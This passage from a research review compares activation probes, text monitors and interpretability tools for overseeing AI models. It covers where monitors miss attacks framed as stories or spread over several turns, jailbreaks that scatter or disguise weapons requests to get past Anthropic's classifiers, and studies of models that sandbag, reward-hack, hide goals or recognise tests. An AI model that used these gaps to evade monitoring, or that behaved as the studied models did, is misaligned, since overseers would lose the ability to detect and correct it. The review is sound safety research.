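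Some of the probe's mistakes came from its sensitivity to single words. It classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but stopped doing so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also miss requests that described unethical aims in ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering".

Google's results give a more detailed picture of the differences:

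| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

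The probe did well on known jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards, but it missed about twice as many attacks as Flash when the harmful request developed over a conversation or was part of a story. A different threshold couldn't explain this pattern, because changing the probe's threshold would raise or lower its misses on every kind of attack.

Because of these differences, Google's cascade, described in the previous section, could improve on both monitors, and it could at least match Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the cascade sends a request to Flash only when the probe's score is inconclusive. If an attack written as a story gets a very low probe score, it never reaches Flash, even if Flash would have classified it correctly. To benefit from the text monitor's strengths, a company should also send it a random sample of the requests that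 the probe passes.

### Warnings before the model finishes reasoning

Chan and colleagues tested whether a monitor could predict a model's answer from its reasoning. They gave harmful requests to five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The written reasoning was often a poor predictor of whether a model would refuse or comply. In one example, the model concluded that a task was illegal and then gave instructions for it.

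For one of the models, a linear probe achieved F1 scores between 69 and 74 for identifying safe answers on three sets of requests, while the best text-based method scored between 52 and 65. The probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students on a smaller test of 60 cases. The students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they relied on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

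The probe's lead was less consistent on other models. On two of them, it had the higher F1 score, but on a measure that covers all thresholds, a harmfulness classifier that judged the reasoning paragraph by paragraph did about as well on one and better on the other. The probe was trained on examples of the particular model's behavior, while GPT-4.1 was given at most 100 such examples in its instructions and the harmfulness classifiers weren't trained for this prediction at all. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore come from this training, which a text monitor could also be given.

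After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict whether the model would comply in an answer that came up to 50 sentences later. An operator could use this warning to stop the model before it wrote any of the answer. A text monitor can also give early warning by reading unfinished reasoning, but a probe can check after every sentence without a new call to a language model.

*Doomed from the Start* (2026) compares a probe with a monitor of simple behavioural features for the early abandonment of agent runs that are likely to fail. Both had the same recall target. For one small agent on a shopping task, the probe saved 41.6% and the behavioural monitor 9.9%. For another agent on a crafting game, the savings were 42.2% and 24.8%. Adding the behavioural features to the probe brought no further benefit. These results are good evidence for choosing a probe over equally quick measures of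 behaviour, but they don't show how the probe would compare with a language model that reads the whole run.

### What the text may leave out

The most ambitious claim is that probes can detect things no text monitor would find. As an illustration, FAR.AI trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal. The model's denials were convincing when a text monitor questioned it. But this shows only that questioning failed, since the example doesn't include a probe that succeeded. The conversation that the monitor read contained no evidence of the goal, but someone who compared a few dozen physics answers would probably notice the word.

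*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder test, in which a red team trained five models, some to underperform deliberately under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify which ones. Methods that used only the models' text failed because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model too well. Linear probes were more promising, but the red team had instilled behaviours that could mislead a naively applied probe. Further training was the most effective way to recover the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore full performance. However, this training sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming deliberately, so they could be misidentified.

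A model can also leave information out of its text that is still present in its activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models that had learned to avoid revealing a secret word. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, could still find the word. But further training could teach the oracle to miss it, even though it was still recoverable from the activations. An oracle that reports nothing may therefore have missed something, so a company would have to test it regularly on secrets the company had planted.

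*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack et al., 2025) studies how much internal access adds to a good text monitor, which none of the work above measures. Gao describes the paper as evaluating internal access relative to a black-box monitor. This comparison is the right one for a company deciding whether to add a probe, because a probe with a high AUROC may add nothing if it catches only the lies that the text monitor already catches.

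Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire report that their probes caught cases of reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors missed. In reward hacking, a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. They found it in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three agent benchmarks. They also report that the probes worked well on tasks beyond the simple coding examples they were built from. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

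The claim that the probe catches some cases another monitor misses is also fairly weak, because two equally good monitors will usually each do this. To judge the probe's value, a company would need to know how many cases each monitor caught that the other missed, at the same false alarm rate. Cheating is also very common in the benchmarks but may be rare in ordinary use, which would make false alarms a bigger problem there.

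It is also not certain what the probe detects. To interpret its direction, the researchers looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. These texts suggest that the direction is related to cheating, but the model was reading about cheating rather than doing it. The probe might therefore flag an honest agent that reviews another agent's cheating, or that considers a shortcut and rejects it. Transcripts of those situations would be a good test.

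### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Gao's audit examines whether probes that rank cases well can also support an alarm. On each of four tasks, Gao compared a text-only monitor, a probe, and a combination of the two, with thresholds set on separate cases to limit false alarms to 5% or 10%.

The first task uses McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. The second is to predict whether a small Llama model will refuse a request before it writes anything. In the third, an agent has just read a planted instruction, and the monitor must predict whether it will obey. This task comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The results for these three were:

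| | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations: text | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| High-stakes conversations: probe | 0.945 | 50% | 65% |
| High-stakes conversations: both | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals: text | 0.899 | 61% | 74% |
| Refusals: probe | 0.934 | 72% | 78% |
| Refusals: both | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Planted instructions: text | 0.786 | 2 of 38 | 22 of 38 |
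| Planted instructions: probe | 0.803 | 2 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Planted instructions: both | 0.799 | 1 of 38 | 22 of 38 |

Activations clearly helped on the first two tasks at the 5% limit, raising the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points for high-stakes conversations and 11 for refusals. However, the text monitor for high-stakes conversations relied on the words in the request and didn't include a language model, so a company with a good text monitor would probably gain less than 26 points. The text monitor for refusals was stronger because it included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model. Even the combined monitors missed more than a quarter of the cases at the 5% limit, despite AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. Gao had required at least 80% detection at both limits, which none of the monitors achieved.

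AgentDojo was much harder. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and counted a case as caught if at least one attempt that obeyed the planted instruction triggered an alarm. At the 5% limit, neither text nor activations caught more than 2 of the 38 cases. A second probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 when Gao scored each attempt separately, but it caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% limit. It usually scored harmful attempts higher than harmless ones, but never higher than the few harmless attempts that determined the threshold.

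At the 10% limit, the three monitors in the table caught more than half of the cases, but their false alarm rates were 19% to 20%. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the probe's less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold. The text monitor had the same problem, so this isn't a weakness specific to probes.

Some of the missed cases may have been unpredictable. In 31 of the 38 cases, the agent obeyed the instruction in some attempts and ignored it in others. If the attempts looked alike when the monitor read them, neither the text nor the activations could have fully determined what the agent would do next, because the model chooses each word partly at random.

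The AgentDojo results are also based on only 38 harmful cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 before the test and therefore labels the evidence insufficient. The test used one 7-billion-parameter agent and one type of attack, and it ran each case ten times, which makes the results less relevant to a company that runs each task once. When Gao looked only at the first attempt, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% limit and the combination caught 2. These numbers are too small to show which monitor is better, but they show how much the result depends on the alarm unit.

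On the fourth task, predicting when a web-browsing agent would fail, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874 and the text monitor 0.850. Gao could not test an alarm on this task because the 23 independent harmless cases available for setting thresholds were too few, even for the 10% limit.

Gao also found that training a monitor for a better AUROC can be the wrong goal. For refusals, a version trained specifically for low false alarm rates had a lower AUROC (0.918 instead of 0.934) but caught 81% of cases at the 10% false alarm limit, up from 78%. The same approach with a 5% limit made detection worse, and Gao tried the approach after seeing the test results, so it needs further testing.

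### How much depends on the original activations

If a probe detects something specific to the moment a model misbehaved, it should do worse when it reads activations from another run with the same text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 12 to 32 billion parameters.

In the main task, a model read a forum post and decided whether its author had behaved badly. The prompt also contained a hint favouring one answer, and the monitor had to work out whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In a second task, the model reviewed a code change that came with a planted instruction to accept it. In both tasks, the model gave a one-word answer and wrote no reasoning, so a monitor had no chain of thought to read.

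The monitor was a small set of extra weights that became active only after the model had answered. It used the model's stored internal state to answer a yes-or-no question about what had happened. As a check, the researchers added a random signal, unrelated to the text, to the activations. The monitor learned to read it, so it could use information that existed only inside the model.

They then trained more monitors on activations from altered versions of each conversation to predict what the model had done in the original. One version paraphrased the text. Another kept the exact words but put the whole conversation into a single user message. A third only added an instruction at the start.

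On the forum posts, monitors trained on the original activations had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and those trained on the two versions with the exact words had 0.95 to 0.97. The advantage of the original activations over the best altered version was at most 0.014, and for one of the four models it was indistinguishable from zero. Paraphrasing lowered AUROCs more, to between 0.87 and 0.91. A simple measure of how strongly the model had preferred its answer over the alternative reached 0.92 to 0.96 without any training.

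So most of what the monitor needed was available whenever the same model processed the same words. This weakens the idea that the original activations hold a unique record of why the model acted as it did. The result doesn't show that an outside text monitor would do equally well, because all the altered versions used the monitored model's own activations. When a model processes the same words again, it probably repeats much of the same computation.

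The original activations were more useful in difficult cases, where paraphrasing a post changed the answer the model gave without the hint. All the monitors did worse on these posts, but the one with the original activations did best on every model, often by a larger margin than before. The simple measure of preference fell by as much as 0.275. A company may care most about such borderline cases, and an average over all cases understates the benefit for them. Original activations also helped when the monitor had to predict the effect of a hint the model hadn't yet seen.

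*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined methods that describe a model's activations in words. On some of the tasks used to evaluate these methods, a language model given only the original input did as well. Success on those tasks therefore doesn't show that a method revealed anything about the model's internals.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked AI agents to predict how changing a model's prompt would change its behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that the tools that read activations provided no insight beyond the chain of thought, but argues that they can still help find which internal representations carry the influence of a prompt change. This supports using them to investigate a known failure, but not adding them to an alarm that has to predict one.

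### New inputs and new versions of the model

Long prompts are the clearest example of probes failing on unfamiliar inputs. Google researchers trained several probes on short requests and tested them on attacks hidden in very large amounts of code. An attention probe missed 88% of these attacks, and a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99%. The same probes missed only 10% and 14% of short attacks, so a test on short requests would not have revealed the problem.

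Better pooling largely solved this problem, as the selected probe missed 3% of the long attacks even though it was also trained only on short requests. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its misses to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much to train. One text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, missed 55% of the long attacks. FAR.AI still expects text monitors to generally handle unfamiliar inputs better because, unlike probes, they start with broad knowledge of the world.

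Updates to the monitored model are a problem only for probes that are kept fixed. Duan trained probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and tested them after twelve kinds of model update.

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to reduce running costs, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, the AUROC fell below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable, in about one case in seven. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for requests the model should refuse were the most stable.

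Across all the updates, the harmful-request probes had a median AUROC loss of only 0.024, but their median recall at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. A company that checked only AUROC after an update could therefore miss a serious decline in the share of harmful requests the probes catch.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still there but had moved to a different direction in activation space. In a separate test, Duan realigned the activations without new labels, which fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. On this evidence, a company doesn't have to retrain its probes after every update, but it should test them after any fine-tuning. For that test, it needs to keep a set of labelled cases and recheck the alarm threshold as well as the ranking.

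## Tests of the units used to read a model's interior

Most of the internal monitors described so far read a single direction in a model's activations, fitted to labelled examples. Researchers can also read smaller units, such as single neurons, or have a second model describe a whole activation in words. In tests so far, a direction fitted this way has usually been the best way to flag a known problem. The other units have been more useful for investigating why a model did something.

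### From single neurons to written descriptions

Neurons are the smallest of these units. A neuron computes one number from the activations that reach it, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that number, and adds the result to the activations that later layers use. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training, but researchers still have to work out what each one does, usually from the passages that activate it most strongly.

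Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents them with overlapping sets of neurons.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this overlap. Each is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained one on about 144 billion tokens, using activations from GPT-4o and its base model. Its dictionary had about 512,000 features, of which 64 could be active on any one token. This training needs no labels,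 but a person or a model must then study what activates each feature in order to name it.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, translates an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to use. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a model's later computation would change if each activation changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get the linear map it uses at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy values from some positions spoil the average. Their improved lens groups similar activations, computes a separate map for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In preliminary tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

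Just before action 14 in the coding session, such a list might include "public" and "upload", but it wouldn't show whether the model was about to use a public link or had decided against it. A natural language autoencoder, which writes whole sentences about an activation, could in principle make that distinction.

The units differ greatly in what they require and what they give an overseer:

| Unit | Labels | Training | Work per token in use | What an overseer gets |
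|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | None | None | Almost none | A number that someone must interpret |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | None, unless a classifier combines several | A second network, on billions of tokens | One dot product per feature | A number with an approximate name |
| Trained direction | From one pair of prompts to thousands of examples | Very little | One dot product | A number for one known problem |
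| Jacobian lens | None | One average per layer | One matrix multiplication | A ranked list of words |
| Written description | None, but another model's summaries to start from | Two copies of the model | About 500 tokens of writing | A few short paragraphs |

### Why a finer split may not help

Sparse autoencoder features are computed from activations, so by Blackwell's theorem they can't carry more information than the activations. They usually carry less, because the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly. Splitting activations into features can therefore help only if it makes the useful information easier to find, for instance from fewer labelled examples.

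An autoencoder can also make a concept harder to detect by splitting it across several features. Suppose it has no feature for getting around a rule, but has separate features for legal loopholes, software workarounds and permission errors. An alarm on any one of them would miss many cases, and an alarm on all of them would flag a lot of legitimate work. A developer could use labelled examples to learn how to weight the features, but could also use the same examples to train a probe directly on the model's activations.

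Combining small units by hand has a similar weakness. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that replaces broad labels such as "cybercrime" with small elements such as "create content" and "personal information". Logical rules combine these elements to detect specific threats, such as phishing. A reviewer could see which elements triggered an alarm, which a bare score would not show. But a rule that requires several elements fails if the monitor misses any of them. If the monitor detects each element 90% of the time, independently of the others, a rule that needs three elements catches only 73% of cases.

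A unit's name can also mislead. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts. One is a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and the other asks who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Neurons appeared to mix unrelated concepts less when the researchers examined what they add to the output. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

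A feature may also respond to a concept but have little influence on what the model does. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". Munigety used an autoencoder to find features that responded strongly to particular names. With fifteen of them removed at once, the model still completed 98% of the test sentences correctly, and the most selective features tended to have the least effect on the answer. When Munigety changed the sentences, the features often still responded but lost much of their influence.

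This may not matter for an alarm, because a feature the model hardly uses can still be a reliable sign of something. It does matter to an investigator who wants to explain or change the behaviour. The experiment covers only one grammatical task on a very small model, so its figures may not apply to current systems.

### Sparse autoencoder features against plain probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better than a plain probe on inputs unlike the training data. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that this prediction was largely false. The team also got poor results when using features to remove unwanted knowledge from models, and it gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

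Other comparisons have been mixed. Tillman and Mossing cite two from 2025, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues at DeepMind, which found little or no benefit from features unless the classifier used each feature's highest value across the tokens. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that features had advantages in a few situations for classifying bioweapons content, but they described raw activations as a strong baseline that avoids considerable complexity.

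Tillman and Mossing's own results were more favourable to features. They tested ways to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They took each feature's highest value in each text, kept the roughly 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier worked better than probes on raw activations when no computation was available for running the model again.

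When there was, they instead recommend adding a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, running the model on both, and training a probe on the resulting activations. This needed fewer labelled examples and generalised well. A company checking for several kinds of harm can put the question at the end, so that the model processes the passage only once.

Part of the features' advantage may come from using their highest values across tokens, since the earlier comparisons found a benefit only when researchers did this. The method saves computation only when the monitor is running. Training the autoencoder takes a lot of computation, so the method makes more sense if the developer already has one or can use it for many monitors.

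A test of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also compared simple directions with autoencoder features. Nanda and colleagues recount that Anthropic found the rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did not work better. This is another case in which a simple direction for a known concept was enough, although here it was used to intervene on the model rather than to raise an alarm.

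### Neurons chosen without labels

A company may need to detect a new kind of harm before it has any examples of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons in open models could be used to do this. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words they contributed according to the Jacobian lens.

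The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could therefore serve as a temporary detector. The company could use its plentiful harmless traffic to set a threshold, but it would still need harmful cases to measure recall.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that neurons are interpretable. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. Another model, given a short description of a neuron, could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it.

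However, that accuracy comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test. A monitor for weapons instructions has to distinguish them from harmless text on similar subjects, such as a chemistry lesson. Tigges and colleagues work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result.

### How a model learns to describe its activations

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into text and then tries to recover the activation from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one in four steps.

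1. The model under study processes a large amount of text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error. The reconstructor learns from the difference between its output and the original, while the verbalizer receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match.

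If h is the original activation, ĥ the reproduction and h̄ the average activation, the quality of the match is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and reproducing the activations perfectly would score 1. The paper's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions leave out a substantial part of what the activations contain.

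The score doesn't require the text to make sense, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in their ordinary meaning.

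An experiment with a rhyme gave some evidence that the descriptions also capture something the model uses. The description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the end of a poem's first line suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

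### An audit for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether written descriptions help an auditor discover why a model misbehaves. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide its reason for doing so.

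The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and use tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models, but not if it only listed the habits.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, auditors won 12% to 15% of the time with written descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them. These autoencoders were trained only on general data. In earlier work, auditors succeeded with an autoencoder that was also trained on the invented documents.

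The descriptions made success at least four times as likely, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not the motive. The researchers used an earlier layer because previous work had located the relevant concept there, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have this information. When the auditor could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it found the invented study almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found.

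### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic also used written descriptions in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. If a model recognises a safety test, it may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not mention its suspicion.

To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activations at each one. Another model checked the descriptions for signs that Claude took the situation to be a test. A transcript was counted if at least one description showed such signs.

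The method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never wrote about being tested. It flagged 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude wrote nothing about being tested. The method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, but in both the user was designing evaluations. This suggests that the topic of a conversation can trigger a false alarm, as it did with the probes described earlier.

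Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect whether it does. More realistic prompts gave an equal or lower measured rate of suspicion on all eleven evaluations they rewrote, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations raised the rate on six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. These checks support using the method to compare tests. They do not establish that 26% is the true share of problems on which Claude was suspicious, because the rule of counting a transcript after one positive description in 50 is arbitrary, and sampling more tokens would tend to raise the percentage.

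In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, reading its responses revealed awareness that it was being tested more often than the descriptions did. Claude's written suspicions took up only a small part of responses that ran to thousands of tokens, so the random sample of tokens often missed them. The descriptions did not mention a suspicion even at tokens next to the written one.

The same problem would arise in the coding session. A random sample of 50 of its 6,000 tokens would have only about a 28% chance of including any of the 40 where the model weighs the data rule. A detailed description of a few tokens can therefore miss something that a simple probe run on every token would detect.

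### What the descriptions get wrong

Written descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. In the rhyme experiment, one contained the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared in neither the poem nor the prompt. The rate of false statements did not fall during training. Statements were more often correct when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

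An investigator can check these statements against the transcript, but not statements about what the model was thinking, which are usually the interesting ones. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of practical interpretability work, objects that the verbalizer can invent the thinking an overseer wants to monitor, and that nobody can trace a statement to the part of the activation that led to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then test with other methods.

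One of their cases shows why this is necessary. They rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had disagreed. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of autoencoder features showed that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied more on its own result. An automatic alarm for descriptions that mention deception would have been misleading in this session.

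### Investigating a few cases and monitoring all of them

Describing every token of the coding session would take about 3 million tokens, 500 times the session's length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A monitor also needs a number to compare with its threshold. Another model can turn descriptions into a score, as in the tests for evaluation awareness, but this takes more compute and adds another source of error. A trained direction provides the number immediately, which is one reason companies use probes to screen live traffic.

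An investigator with one puzzling case often doesn't know what to look for, so a description that raises an unexpected possibility is valuable, and a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

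Smaller units can also help with investigations. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and selecting the autoencoder features whose activity changed most. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to study methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

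A company could use a probe to select which tokens a verbalizer describes. If the probe's score rose over the 40 tokens about the data rule, the verbalizer could describe only those, producing about 20,000 tokens of text. Because the 40 tokens are adjacent, a reviewer could also check which statements recur across their descriptions. None of the tests above covers this combination, and it would still miss anything the probe missed.

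### Two teams change their priorities

Many interpretability researchers long hoped to explain a neural network completely by breaking it into understandable parts and working out how they interact. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from this goal. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measures progress on concrete tasks, and starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe.

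Nanda and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant errors, which show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which hides what the first part did. Agents add complexity because they act over many steps and use tools. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model. For a known problem, it recommends building a dataset to study that problem directly.

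Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey cites recent incidents that needed investigation and the concern that text monitors will catch less as models do more of their reasoning internally. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

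There is still a case for complete understanding. A full account of a model's mechanisms might reveal a problem nobody had thought of, while a probe can find only a problem somebody has defined. A full account could also support the claim that a model has no hidden motive, which an audit can't do just by failing to find one. One reader of the DeepMind post argued that planning for near-term impact discourages important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental improvements.

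Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that the prospects for complete understanding are better than they seemed. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata presents the broader argument as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, readable neurons would remove only the first of DeepMind's obstacles. Researchers would still have to explain how a very large number of neurons together lead an agent to upload a file on its fourteenth action.

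## Monitoring systems in use at AI companies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all built cascades in which a quick check screens all traffic and a more capable monitor examines only what that check flags. Their published results give a fairly good idea of what these systems cost to run and how often they interrupt people, but a much poorer idea of how much harm they miss.

### Why Anthropic judges a request and its reply together

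Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help from its Claude models with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each classifier is a language model trained on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, the constitution. In the previous version, one classifier read the user's request, and a smaller one read the model's reply without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this arrangement.

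In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a harmful question through harmless material, such as a long piece of code, and asks the model to put them together and answer. The request then looks like ordinary code to the classifier that checks it. In an obfuscation attack, the user tells the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical ingredients "food flavorings", so that the reply looks something like a recipe to the classifier that checks replies.

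These tricks also make the model worse at answering. One such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The difference suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The new version replaces the previous pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request before the model answers, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, along with the conversation so far. An alarm blocks the rest of the reply. The server stores the classifier's earlier computation, so the classifier doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for every batch. It uses about 50% more compute than the previous pair even so, because a larger model now checks the replies.

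Anthropic paid people to attack this system and its successors. Their goal was a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table shows the results for four systems, including two cascades that the researchers built after the exchange classifier:

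| | Cost (previous version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about half as often per attempt as in the previous version, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally strong and the attempts independent, a gap at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. Chance alone would produce a difference that large from the previous version only about one time in 20, although the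 questions and payments changed between tests.

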